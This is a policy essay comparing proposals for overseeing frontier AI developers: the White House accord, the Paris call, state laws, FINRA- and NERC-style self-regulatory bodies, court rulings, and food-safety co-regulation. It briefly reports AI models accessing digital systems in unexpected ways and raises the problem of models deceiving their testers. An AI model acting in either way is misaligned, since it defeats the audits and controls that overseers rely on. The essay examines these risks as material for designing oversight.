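Five days after the report on SAFA, the White House announced its own agreement. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan built on independent audits and "robust internal controls", with a committee of each company's board reviewing compliance. The accord is broader than SAFA because it includes Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives had reportedly helped to stop the earlier order. They may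 have found this one easier to accept because it creates no regulator.

Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them at the announcement. But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says that the administration was considering whether to give the accord legal force. If the companies believed it might, they would have had more reason to keep their promises.

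In October the White House set up a task force to oversee the work, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force adopted a charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The FTC chairman's role could matter because the commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. A developer that advertised that it followed the accord but did not might face a case under existing law, although the FTC would have to prove the deception.

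The task force and the six companies set the first deadlines on 3 December. By 31 December, also the deadline for the external auditor, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce how and when it will introduce controls over critical areas, including cybersecurity and biology. CNA quotes the White House as saying that these controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The summer's incidents involved roughly this kind of access. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027.

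The auditors will therefore start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. An auditor who starts early can warn a company that a planned control will be impossible to verify. But the company writes the standard while paying the auditor, and both have an interest in making it easy to meet.

Common audit standards would reduce that problem. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*, the signatories stressed the need for them on 3 December and agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum began by publishing optional guidance and now has a part in carrying out an agreement with the White House. The state has not delegated any power to it, but officials now have a reason to treat it as the industry's spokesman, which is one of the first steps towards public status in Streeck and Schmitter's account.

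Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor, which said the meeting added "heft" to the accord but still called it nonbinding. Officials and companies agreed on the headings and dates together, which is co-drafting, and each company then fills in the controls itself, which is self-regulation. The public will know if a company misses a deadline, but will find it harder to tell whether a company that met every deadline has adopted controls that work.

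### The Paris call

Several American developers also made promises abroad. On 9 November the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, along with ten companies and several civil society groups. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) lists Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies. Google, Meta, Nvidia, xAI and the American government are not listed as signatories, though the call remains open to new ones.

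The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) states that no country, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. According to Sabah, the signatories promised a common approach to evaluating advanced models, accountability throughout the industry, shared information with early warnings, and mechanisms for shutting AI systems down. The French safety group CeSIA objected that the call lacks enforcement power, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

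CeSIA's objection is fair if the call is meant to work as regulation. The call names no regulator, and its six governments host few of the largest developers, so they could do little to a company that broke its word. The call's more useful contribution may be the common approach to evaluation. If several governments accept the same tests, a developer needs to produce only one set of results, and SAFA would have to adopt those tests or explain why its own are better. For now the call is a joint declaration, which ranks below co-drafting on the ladder, because it commits states and companies to write standards later but contains none itself.

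### State laws as threat and recognition

Congress has been slow to regulate American AI developers and the White House is unwilling to, so the strongest government pressure on them comes from the states. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main requirements apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

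SB 53 largely lets developers decide what their frameworks contain, so in practice it makes a developer's own promises enforceable. It also requires developers to describe how they use national and international standards and practices the industry agrees on. This could give SAFA some legal weight without federal recognition. If its standards became the industry's consensus, a large developer would have to account for them in its framework, and California could penalise it for departing from what it had published. American courts gave force in a similar way to the ostensibly voluntary standards that Streeck and Schmitter described.

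New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq. It also requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks, but gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. OpenAI says Illinois's SB 315 has the same core requirements as these two laws. Legislators wrote these laws after hearing from industry, so they belong on the lowest rung, but they affect every rung above it. For example, a developer that left SAFA would still have to publish a framework under California law.

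SB 813 is one of two other California measures on the private bodies that might do the checking. As Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, the bill would let the attorney general license private organisations to certify AI developers. A certified developer could use the certificate as a defence in some lawsuits over injury or damage. Fathom supported the idea. In that form, the bill offers a bargain much like Ball's. The legal protection would give the private rules public authority. Without it, a certificate would be a mark of quality that customers could value or ignore. In its blueprint, OpenAI argues against blanket protection of this kind because it thinks developers should remain accountable for severe harm.

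AB 1405, as Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it in the same year, would create a state register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. This overlaps with SAFA's reported plan to accredit auditors. Who keeps the register matters because the developers are the auditors' customers. The state could remove an auditor from a public register for being too lenient, but if the industry keeps the only register, an auditor may have more to fear from being too strict.

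OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on the same frontier risks once a comprehensive federal framework is in place. A federal law that made CAISI's evaluations compulsory and its standards enforceable could put more pressure on developers than the state laws do. If Congress overrode the state laws before creating such requirements, and left the rest to a voluntary accord and a private standards authority, developers would lose their most immediate reason to accept a standard that costs them money.

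## How a supervised self-regulatory body is built

Google's FARO and the standards body that Demis Hassabis proposed both copy the supervised self-regulatory organization (SRO), which the United States has used in finance since the 1930s. The two best-known examples are the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC).

The Maloney Act of 1938 let associations of stockbrokers regulate their members under SEC supervision. FINRA took over this work in 2007. NERC began in 1968 as a voluntary council of electricity companies, and its members could ignore its standards. In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Two years later Congress made reliability standards compulsory, and in 2006 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) chose NERC to write and enforce them.

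Hassabis proposes that AI standards start out voluntary and later become compulsory. Electricity standards took 37 years to make that change, and it took a disaster to bring it about. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that Yoshua Bengio, who helped chair the drafting of the European code, sees the practical case for starting with voluntary standards but wants a precise plan for ending the voluntary phase.

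The companies' proposals leave out most of the details that would determine whether such a body works. Mark Thomas, a Harvard law graduate, tries to supply them in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026). He had proposed a supervised AI body in April 2026, before Google and Hassabis did.

### Who has to belong

With few exceptions, a firm that trades securities for customers must join FINRA. NERC keeps a register of companies that own, operate or use the high-voltage grid, and a company on the register must follow the standards whether or not it becomes a member.

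Both systems have a weak point in how they define who or what the rules cover. A broker who dislikes FINRA's rules can sometimes reorganise as an investment adviser, which the SEC or a state regulates directly. In electricity, NERC's definition of the grid used to let each region decide which lines counted. FERC objected in 2010 and ordered NERC to rewrite it. The new definition, which FERC approved in 2012, generally covers equipment that runs at 100 kilovolts or more.

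Under Thomas's proposal, the body would cover any company with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ computing operations, and the supervisor, not the industry, would update that threshold. Membership determines who bears the cost of the rules and who votes on them, so established developers would want to set the threshold to suit themselves. The supervisor could also designate individual companies as members if they had arranged their business to avoid membership.

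*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a rival plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), uses the same computing threshold but covers only developers that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. As computing gets cheaper, a start-up might spend only $60 million to train a model that meets the computing threshold. The start-up would then belong to Thomas's body but fall outside ARI's rules. Thomas wants start-ups in the body so that somebody represents them, and thinks the cost of taking part is small compared with the cost of training.

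Under Thomas's plan, foreign developers would have to follow the rules but would not get a vote. He argues that their staff could not obtain the security clearances needed for some tests, and that foreign companies already list their shares on American exchanges under rules they had no part in writing. American cloud companies could offer a foreign model only if the SRO had certified it. The supervisor, not the SRO, would write the rules for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The SRO's members sell closed models and would profit from strict rules for these free competitors.

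### Who sits on the board

FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, according to Thomas. Even if the industry governors all vote together, they need two public governors to form a majority. Public governors may not have a material business relationship with a member firm. FINRA also divides some of the industry seats by size of firm, so that small brokers do not depend on large banks to represent them.

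All of NERC's trustees except its chief executive are independent of the industry. But representatives of the companies and other interested groups elect them, so the industry still has a say in which outsiders are chosen.

A public majority can weaken without anybody changing the rules. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Council on Foreign Relations, July 2026) calls this "composition drift". The public governors acquire conflicts of interest, and the board gradually pays less attention to the public. For example, a professor might join the board with no ties to any developer and later take research money from a foundation that a developer funds. On a board like FINRA's, two such cases could be enough to undo the public majority.

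In Thomas's plan, independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. Developers would elect the industry governors together, because a board with one seat per company would become too large and would let each company push for rules that hurt its rivals. An independent candidate would need the votes of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independents. The supervisor could veto the choice.

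Thomas requires both majorities because he wants governors whom the industry respects. But the rule also lets developers block anyone they consider hostile, so a candidate who had spent years criticising their safety tests would probably be rejected. Requiring only the independents' approval would remove the industry's veto, but developers might then fight the board at every step.

Thomas also wants to protect the board from the White House. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners without cause, as Bracewell's *Spring 2026 Supreme Court Decisions* explains. Thomas concludes that no supervising agency can now be counted on to stay independent, so the private board itself must be independent. Its members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

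That solution has a legal weakness. The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* argues that the directors of a private body with power to issue binding federal rules are government officers under the Constitution. The president, a department head or a court would then have to appoint them. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this argument in a case about horseracing. If the Supreme Court accepted it, developers could no longer elect anyone to Thomas's board.

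### Who pays

FINRA gets most of its money from fees on the brokers it regulates and receives no tax money. NERC charges utilities roughly in proportion to the electricity they deliver, and customers ultimately pay through their bills. FERC, which supervises NERC, approves its budget each year and so sees in advance how many auditors NERC plans to employ.

The formula for dividing a regulator's costs can cause as much trouble as the total amount. The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private body that regulates American thoroughbred racing under the FTC, at first based its fees partly on prize money. Churchill Downs, which runs the Kentucky Derby, sued over a bill of roughly $2 million. In April 2026 a federal court found the formula "arbitrary and capricious", according to *Off to the Races*, from the law firm FBT Gibbons. The authority has since switched to charging for each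 horse that starts a race.

Thomas proposes a levy on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. He estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, so a body with 200 of them would need $200 million for salaries alone. If four developers split that equally, each could threaten to withhold a quarter of the money. A 0.2 percent levy on $100 billion of annual spending on computing would raise the same amount, and no developer could threaten to withhold a large share. Congress would set a minimum and maximum rate. However, Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell computing power and also develop models, so the levy would not fully separate the body's funding from developers.

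Nguyen and colleagues want to separate evaluators from developers more fully. They compare developers that fund their own evaluators with companies that pay for their own credit ratings. A company that sells a bond pays an agency to grade how likely the company is to repay the money. If it expects a poor grade, it can hire another agency, so every agency has a reason to be generous. Before the financial crisis of 2008, agencies gave top grades to many mortgage securities that later failed.

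The comparison doesn't fit FINRA very well. A broker pays FINRA but can't hire a more lenient regulator, so FINRA doesn't lose a customer when it makes a harsh decision. The industry has to influence it through its board and budget instead, which takes longer and requires allies. The comparison fits private auditors much better. Under the White House accord, each company appoints its own external auditor, and an auditor with a reputation for failing models may get no work.

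To prevent this, Nguyen and colleagues would separate three jobs and fund each differently. Only funders outside the industry would pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". Developers could pay for shared testing equipment and software, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that produces AI benchmarks. Institutions with a public-interest record would do the evaluations, such as the research organisation RAND for national security and the Center for Democracy & Technology for civil rights. Developers would also have to commit money and access to their models together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

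The division is sensible, but it would be hard to maintain. A specification might require that a model not give serious help to someone building a biological weapon. Somebody then has to choose the test questions and decide what score counts as serious help, and much of that work happens in the testing software that developers would pay for. The division also needs a source of neutral money. Congress is the obvious one, but Thomas prefers a levy because he considers congressional funding unstable.

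### From proposal to binding rule

FINRA's staff usually draft its rules, consult committees of industry members and ask for public comments. Once the board agrees, FINRA files the rule with the SEC, which asks for comments again and decides whether to approve it. NERC gives companies a more direct role by letting them vote on the text.

NERC's standard on the physical security of substations, CIP-014, went through the whole procedure in 2014. In April 2013, unknown gunmen had fired on the Metcalf substation in California and damaged 17 transformers. On 7 March 2014, FERC ordered NERC to propose a security standard within 90 days. NERC shortened its usual comment periods, and a team mostly from the industry wrote a draft.

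The voters on the standard were divided into ten groups, called segments, including transmission owners, generators, small consumers and government regulators. NERC weighted the votes so that a segment could not win just by turning out more voters, and a standard needed two-thirds of the weighted vote. This one passed in early May. The trustees adopted it on 13 May, and NERC filed it with FERC on 23 May, 77 days after the order. FERC approved it on 20 November, in Order No. 802.

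The industry therefore wrote and passed the text in less than half the time the government took to approve it. This supports Thomas's claim that an SRO can draft faster than an agency, although NERC might have taken much longer without FERC's deadline. The standard also gives the companies a lot of discretion. Owners of the most important substations must assess the danger, have an outside party check their assessment and write a security plan. But they choose the outside party, and the standard does not prescribe particular walls, cameras or guards.

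The standard covered substations whose loss could cause "widespread" instability, and FERC thought that word could be read too narrowly. FERC could not remove the word on its own, so it had to order NERC to do it, and the industry had to vote again. FERC approved the corrected version on 14 July 2015, almost eight months after approving the first.

As Thomas explains, FERC can order NERC to propose a standard on a specific matter but cannot punish an inadequate reply. The SEC, by contrast, can "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules of an SRO such as FINRA without its consent, after following a public procedure. FERC's weaker power protects the engineers' text from officials who may understand it less well, but it also makes the industry's cooperation essential, and the industry does not always cooperate. In August 2024 NERC's board had to invoke a special procedure after a standard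 on how wind and solar plants behave during grid disturbances failed to win enough votes.

When FERC reviews a standard, Congress requires it to give due weight to NERC's technical expertise but forbids it to defer to NERC on how the standard affects competition. The same rule would be useful in AI, because a supervisor could trust developers' engineers on whether a test works and still judge for itself whether only the largest companies could afford to run it.

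Thomas wants to give the AI supervisor both powers, so that it could ask for a rule on a particular subject by a deadline and write its own if the response was inadequate. Without them, he argues, developers would do best to write one set of rules that satisfied the statute and then stop. To keep a political appointee from taking over the drafting, Congress would limit the subjects the supervisor could address and require public comment and a reasoned explanation. Courts would settle disputes.

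The strength of such a threat depends on the supervisor's staff. The European Commission had the legal power to replace late AI standards with its own text but did not plan to use it. Thomas points out that the SEC, Treasury's reported choice of supervisor, lacks the security clearances for cyber and biological tests. (Kahn writes that only the SEC has explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to such bodies and oversee them, but FERC does much the same with NERC under a different law.) Thomas would build the supervisor around CAISI's testing staff and keep it in the Department of Commerce. That staff has had little stability, and Kahn reports that CAISI's director resigned in July 2026 after about three months.

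### Examination and penalties

Six regional organisations carry out most of NERC's audits. When one of them penalises a company, NERC sends a notice to FERC, which has time to review the penalty because it can take effect no sooner than the 31st day afterwards. FINRA examines brokers itself. A broker who disputes a charge goes to a hearing panel and can then appeal to a council inside FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

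Critics of FINRA mostly say it is too lenient with large firms. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the firms that fund it over the investors it should protect, Kahn reports, and whistleblowers say it does little about problem brokers at major firms such as JPMorgan Chase. Brad Bennett, who once ran FINRA's enforcement, thinks the fines are so low that some large firms find it cheaper to pay one every few years than to comply.

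The most specific evidence concerns FINRA's power to label a high-risk firm "restricted" as a warning to investors. In its first year with this power, FINRA labeled no firms. SLCG Economic Consulting used public information on customer complaints, regulatory events and links to expelled firms to identify at least 13 brokerages that it thought should have been labeled. SLCG advises law firms that sue over securities, so it has an interest in finding fault, and its count depends on its own reading of the criteria. But if SLCG was right about even a few of the 13, it is hard to explain why FINRA labeled none.

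In FINRA's favour, it does expel firms and bar brokers, which a voluntary association can rarely risk doing. It also runs BrokerCheck, a free public database in which anyone can look up a broker's disciplinary history. Disclosure of this kind made SLCG's criticism possible. It is unclear whether FINRA does better or worse than the SEC would alone, since the SEC would need many more examiners to take over the work and might also be lenient.

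For AI, Thomas expects examiners to audit a developer from the selection of training data to monitoring after release. A model would have to pass safety tests even if the developer planned to use it only internally. Most disputes would end in a settlement that fixed the problem. A developer that lost a formal decision could appeal to the board, the supervisor and then a court. The SRO would impose the lighter penalties, such as extra testing, while the supervisor would handle large fines and suspensions.

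He also expects developers to press the SRO's examiners to enforce its rules, because some developer will always gain when the SRO enforces a rule that its rivals find expensive. This is plausible for rules that one company meets easily and another does not, but competition will not help where every developer has the same weakness. If nobody has a reliable test for whether a model is deceiving its testers, no company gains by demanding that the SRO look harder. For those cases, Thomas relies on a legal duty to enforce the rules and on a supervisor that can punish the SRO for neglecting that duty.

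Each developer would also name safety officers, who would sit on a committee with their counterparts at other companies and could raise new risks directly with the board. Thomas takes the idea from a technical committee at NERC. The SRO might license these officers, much as professional bodies license lawyers. Officers could then lose their licence for signing off a bad test. If they refused to sign, they could still use the licence to work for another employer.

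### How much power Congress can hand over

American courts apply the private nondelegation doctrine, which lets Congress use a private organisation to help carry out a law only if the organisation remains subordinate to a government agency. The doctrine does not affect a body such as the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI while it holds no public power, but it would apply as soon as Congress made the authority's rules binding.

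Most of the recent cases concern horseracing. Congress created the racing authority in 2020, and in November 2022 the Fifth Circuit struck the law down because the FTC had too little control over the authority's rules. Congress quickly gave the FTC power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the rules, copying the SEC's power over FINRA. FBT Gibbons reports that all three appeals courts to consider the question now accept the authority's rule-making. Thomas notes that some courts have indicated a supervisor must be able to edit an SRO's rules. If that became the general requirement, NERC could face a challenge, because FERC can send a standard back but can't edit it.

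The courts still disagree about enforcement. The authority can investigate a trainer, search the stables, bring a charge and impose a fine before the FTC is involved, and the fine applies during an appeal unless a judge or the FTC suspends it. The Fifth Circuit ruled on 11 June 2026 that this arrangement is unconstitutional. The court did not think a later review by the FTC could cure the problem, because most of the enforcement has happened by then (Thornton, 2026, *Fifth Circuit Rules HISA Enforcement Provisions Are Unconstitutional*). It added that a trainer may settle for a lower fine, in which case the FTC never sees the case.

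The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky and three nearby states, had reached the opposite result on 17 December 2025. It held in *State of Oklahoma v. United States* that the amended law gives the FTC the final say over enforcement as well as rules. The court reasoned that the FTC can use its rule-making power to control how the authority investigates and punishes.

Both courts were reconsidering the matter because the Supreme Court had told them to in June 2025, after it upheld a telephone subsidy programme that a private company helps to run. The company in that case only advised the government agency, which kept control. Oklahoma and other states asked the Supreme Court in May 2026 to overturn the Sixth Circuit's decision (Supreme Court docket, *Oklahoma, et al., Petitioners v. United States, et al*, 2026). The federal government and the racing authority served their replies on 28 August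 (Sauer, *Certificate of Service*, 2026; *Affidavit of Service*, 2026). The Fifth Circuit has meanwhile suspended its own ruling.

FINRA has faced a similar challenge from Alpine Securities, a broker it was trying to expel through a fast-track procedure. Alpine argued that a private body could not do this on its own authority. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington found that Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that FINRA could not expel it before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The court let the rest of FINRA's proceeding continue, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

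The Fifth Circuit thought FINRA had a firmer legal basis than the racing authority because the SEC has stronger powers to control FINRA. The table compares the SEC's powers with those in Thomas's plan.

| Power | SEC over FINRA | FTC over the racing authority | Supervisor in Thomas's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the rules itself | Yes | Yes, since the amendment | Yes, within limits |
| Enforce the rules directly against companies | Yes | No | Yes |
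| Remove the body's directors | Yes | No | No, only the board can |
| End the body's official status | Yes | No | Can penalise the body, but Thomas does not mention ending its status |

Thomas's supervisor would be much stronger than the FTC, mainly because it could enforce the rules itself. But Thomas also protects the board from the president, which removes one of the powers that the Fifth Circuit valued in the SEC. A developer could challenge a penalty by arguing that nobody accountable to the public can dismiss the people who imposed it. Congress could reduce this risk by copying the electricity law and delaying each serious penalty until the supervisor has had time to review it.

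Thomas thinks the full design needs a statute, but says the president could start sooner by using the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers. The agreement would exempt them from antitrust liability. CAISI would approve their testing guidelines, and federal agencies would buy only from companies that followed them. Such a body would have less government power, so it would raise fewer constitutional questions, but a developer with few federal customers could ignore it.

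### If the regulator writes the standards

ARI would avoid most of these problems by having a government regulator set the standards. Developers would contribute information and suggestions, but ARI distinguishes this "input" from "authorship". Each developer would publish a safety framework, as California already requires, and the framework would have to meet minimum federal standards. The regulator would revise the standards on a fixed cycle and could never lower the margin of safety.

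ARI distinguishes between checking whether a developer follows its framework and checking whether the framework is good enough. Google's FARO would at first check only compliance. Private verifiers could eventually help check compliance, but only the government would judge whether a framework is good enough, because that judgment shapes the next set of standards.

At first, government staff would do all the examinations. In a second phase, if enough qualified verifiers emerged, each developer would be examined twice in every area of risk, once by the government and once by an accredited verifier of its choice. In a third phase, the developer would choose one verifier and the government would assign another. The government would still do some of the examinations in every area, so that its staff kept the skills to check the verifiers' work.

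The plan includes several safeguards against the credit-rating problem. Developers would pay into a fund run by the regulator, which would pay the verifiers. No verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. Verifiers would also rotate, and there would be limits on staff moving between verifiers and the developers they examined. Only the government could impose penalties, which would make a nondelegation challenge much less likely to succeed.

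A fund hides who pays, but the developer would still choose the verifier, so a verifier that wanted more work would have a reason to seem easy to deal with. The second examination is the better protection. If the developer's chosen verifier found nothing wrong but the other examiner found a serious fault, the difference would prompt a review, and a dishonest verifier could lose its accreditation. However, if both examiners used the same inadequate test, their results would agree and the problem would go unnoticed.

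Staffing is the larger difficulty. Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency everything he wants for an SRO, including industry funding and freedom to pay high salaries. He doubts that it would, because Congress does not let civil servants earn $1 million a year but has repeatedly created private bodies that can pay what they like. ARI answers that the examiners could work under the special hiring and pay rules of a national laboratory. It allows private verifiers because it expects the government to lack time sooner than it lacks knowledge. If pay under the special rules proved too low, the regulator would have to rely on developers to explain their own models, and the developers' input could come close to writing the standards.

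## How the food industry helps write and check food safety rules

Food producers have helped write and apply the rules for their own trade for about a century. Dairying was one of the first industries scholars studied to develop the concept of private interest government. Streeck and Schmitter's 1985 book has four comparative papers on dairying, including Wyn Grant's on Britain and Frans van Waarden's on the Netherlands.

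In 1933 dairy farmers in England and Wales voted to set up a Milk Marketing Board under a recent Act of Parliament. With few exceptions, farmers then had to register with the board and sell their milk through it. They elected most of its members, and ministers appointed a few. The board pooled its revenue so that farmers earned the same whether their milk was made into cheese or drunk fresh. Later it paid less for milk with high bacterial counts, and a farmer could not avoid the deduction by selling to someone else. The board's monopoly made this quality rule effective, but it also helped farmers bargain for higher prices, at the expense of households. The government ended the monopoly in 1994.

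Around 1900, some traders were mixing cheap margarine into Dutch butter, which hurt the reputation of all Dutch butter in Britain. So Dutch dairy producers set up stations to test their members' butter, and the government supervised the stations and backed their work with an official mark. *Bureaucracy around the state* (van Waarden, 1984) compares the several kinds of collective control that developed in the industry. *Dutch Consociationalism and Corporatism* (van Waarden, 2002) called the Dutch system "a case of institutional persistence", but the Netherlands abolished its statutory commodity boards, including the one for dairy, at the start of 2015.

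Milk suited private interest government because buyers judged the whole industry by its worst members, and a cheap test could identify those members. Grant later edited an international study of food processing, *Business Interests, Organizational Development and Private Interest Government* (1987), which has a chapter on business associations that govern in this way. Industry and the state now share food safety work in several ways.

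| Arrangement | Who drafts | Who approves | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| National hygiene guides in Europe | Trade bodies | National food authorities | Public inspectors |
| Codex Alimentarius, the international food code | Committees of government delegations, often with company staff among them | Member governments | Authorities in countries that adopt the standard |
| Retailers' standards | Retailers' associations, with suppliers and auditors | Retailers | Auditors whom the supplier usually pays |
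| American ingredients "generally recognized as safe" | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, often with consultants or an expert panel | A federal agency, if the manufacturer notifies it |

### The firm writes the plan and the state checks it

Much of modern food safety law relies on a method called hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). The food company Pillsbury developed it in the 1960s with NASA and the US Army to make safe food for astronauts, because testing finished meals could not give enough assurance. Suppose 1 percent of the meals in a large batch contain *Salmonella*. An inspector who tests 60 meals at random has about a 55 percent chance (0.99 to the power of 60) of missing the problem. Finding it 95 percent of the time would take about 300 tests, and each test destroys a meal.

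HACCP controls the process instead. A caterer who cooks chicken starts by listing the hazards, such as *Salmonella* in the raw meat. Cooking is a critical control point because it kills the bacteria. The caterer then sets a critical limit, for example 70°C in the middle of the meat for two minutes, and decides who will measure it and how often. The plan must also state what happens when a piece of chicken doesn't meet the limit, how the caterer will check that the thermometer works, and which records to keep.

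The European Union's Regulation 852/2004 requires nearly every food business beyond the farm to have procedures based on these principles. Each business writes its own plan rather than following a prescribed temperature for each dish. A public inspector then has to judge whether the plan would control the hazards and whether the staff follow it. Checking that staff follow the plan is much easier, since an inspector can compare a temperature log with the plan without knowing much about bacteria.

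In 2005, an outbreak of *E. coli* O157 in South Wales made more than 150 people ill, most of them schoolchildren, and killed a five-year-old boy. A butcher had supplied schools with cooked meat that he packed on the same machine as raw meat. He had a HACCP food safety plan, but a public inquiry led by the microbiologist Hugh Pennington found serious faults in it that inspectors had failed to act on. The butcher had also misled the inspectors, so a better plan might not have prevented the outbreak.

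The United States tried to check results as well as plans. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture required meat plants to adopt HACCP and limited how often their products could test positive for *Salmonella*. Supreme Beef, a Texas processor, failed three rounds of tests, and the department moved to withdraw its inspectors, which would have closed the plant. In 2001 the Fifth Circuit ruled that the department could not withdraw them based on those results alone, because the law concerned conditions inside the plant and the bacteria might have arrived in meat that Supreme Beef bought. Officials could still object to a bad plan, but they had lost the simplest way to prove that a plan wasn't working.

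### Hygiene guides from trade bodies

A small restaurant may have nobody who can write a HACCP plan. Regulation 852/2004 therefore tells governments to encourage national guides to good hygiene practice, which a trade body writes for its own sector. While drafting, the trade body must consult others the guide could affect, such as public authorities and consumer groups. The national authority then assesses whether the trade body consulted properly, whether businesses in the sector could follow the guide, and whether doing so would help them comply with the law. If the guide passes, the authority sends it to the European Commission, which keeps a register.

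Britain's catering guide went through these steps while the country was still in the EU. The British Hospitality Association, which represented hotels and restaurants and is now part of UKHospitality, wrote the guide. The Food Standards Agency, the public body responsible for food safety, assessed and recognised it, and the association published it in 2016. Caterers may comply with the rules in some other way, but local inspectors have to take a recognised guide into account, so a restaurant that follows it has a good answer when an inspector questions its methods.

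British guides of this kind separate what the law requires from what the trade considers good practice. For example, the law in England generally requires caterers to keep chilled food in which dangerous bacteria could grow at 8°C or below, while the usual advice is to set the fridge at 5°C to leave a margin. This protects businesses from inspectors who treat advice as law. It also lets officials see whether the trade has left out a legal requirement.

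The division of labour suits companies with technical staff better than it suits cafés. When HACCP became compulsory, the Food Standards Agency wrote a pack for small caterers, *Safer Food, Better Business*, with simple instructions and a diary to fill in. In effect, the state wrote most of the plan for businesses that could not write one themselves, which was possible because small kitchens have much the same hazards.

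### The international food code

Two United Nations agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Health Organization, created the Codex Alimentarius Commission in 1963 to write international food standards. Work on a standard starts once the Commission approves a proposal for it. A committee prepares a draft, governments and observer organisations comment on it, and the committee revises it. The Commission considers most standards twice before adopting them. Separate panels of scientists advise on matters such as the safe daily intake of an additive.

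Countries are free to ignore Codex standards, but the standards have had more legal weight since the World Trade Organization (WTO) began work in 1995. Under WTO rules, a national food safety measure is presumed lawful if it conforms to Codex. A government that wants a stricter rule may have to justify it scientifically if another country complains. The presumption is similar to the one a company gets by following a European harmonised standard, except that it benefits governments.

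Industry can take part in Codex meetings through observer organisations or as part of a national delegation, whose members each government chooses. *Cracking the Codex* (1993), by Natalie Avery, Martine Drake and Tim Lang, found that of the 2,578 people who attended the meetings between 1989 and 1991, about a quarter represented industry and about 1 percent represented public interest groups. The count is more than thirty years old, and attendance does not prove influence, since a company scientist may say little or only answer a technical question. But with an imbalance that large, delegates would have heard industry's objections to a draft far more often than consumers'.

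Governments still decide, and sometimes they disagree sharply. In 2012 the Commission voted 69 to 67 to allow small residues of ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle leaner, in meat. The scientific advisers had judged the limits safe, but the European Union opposed them, partly because its consumers did not want such drugs in farming at all. Company data about the residues could not have settled that objection.

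### Retailers' standards and paid auditors

Supermarkets became regulators of their suppliers partly because of Britain's Food Safety Act 1990. Under the Act, a shop that sells unsafe food can defend itself in court by proving that it took all reasonable precautions. Supermarkets therefore began inspecting the factories that made their own-brand products, and one factory might receive several retailers' inspectors in a month. In 1998 the British Retail Consortium, a trade association, published a common standard, now called BRCGS, so that one audit could satisfy every retailer.

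Retailers and manufacturers set up the Global Food Safety Initiative (GFSI) in 2000. It compares private standards such as BRCGS with a common benchmark, so that buyers can accept any standard that meets it. Each supplier hires a certification company to audit it against one of these standards. The standards are legally voluntary, but large retailers such as Walmart require their suppliers to be certified.

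Private audits can be strict, but they failed badly in two American outbreaks. The first involved the Peanut Corporation of America, which sold peanut butter and paste to hundreds of food companies. The company paid AIB International to audit its Georgia plant, and in 2008 the auditor rated the plant "superior". Within months, *Salmonella* from the company's products was making people ill. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted 714 cases and linked nine deaths to the outbreak. The company's own tests had found *Salmonella* several times, and it had shipped the products anyway.

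Congressional investigators also found that Nestlé had sent its own auditors to the company's Georgia plant in 2002 and its Texas plant in 2006, and had rejected it as a supplier both times. Kellogg relied on the AIB audits and had to recall products. The visits took place in different years, so they are not directly comparable, but Nestlé's auditors worked for a buyer that would suffer if they missed something. Public inspection also failed, as Georgia officials who inspected the plant for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had found only minor problems.

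In July 2011, a private auditor gave Jensen Farms in Colorado 96 points out of 100, another "superior" rating. *Listeria* on the farm's cantaloupes then killed 33 people, by the CDC's count. The auditor had noted that the farm washed its melons in water without disinfectant. The audit's scoring system allowed this, although FDA guidance recommended otherwise, so even an incorruptible auditor might have given a similar score.

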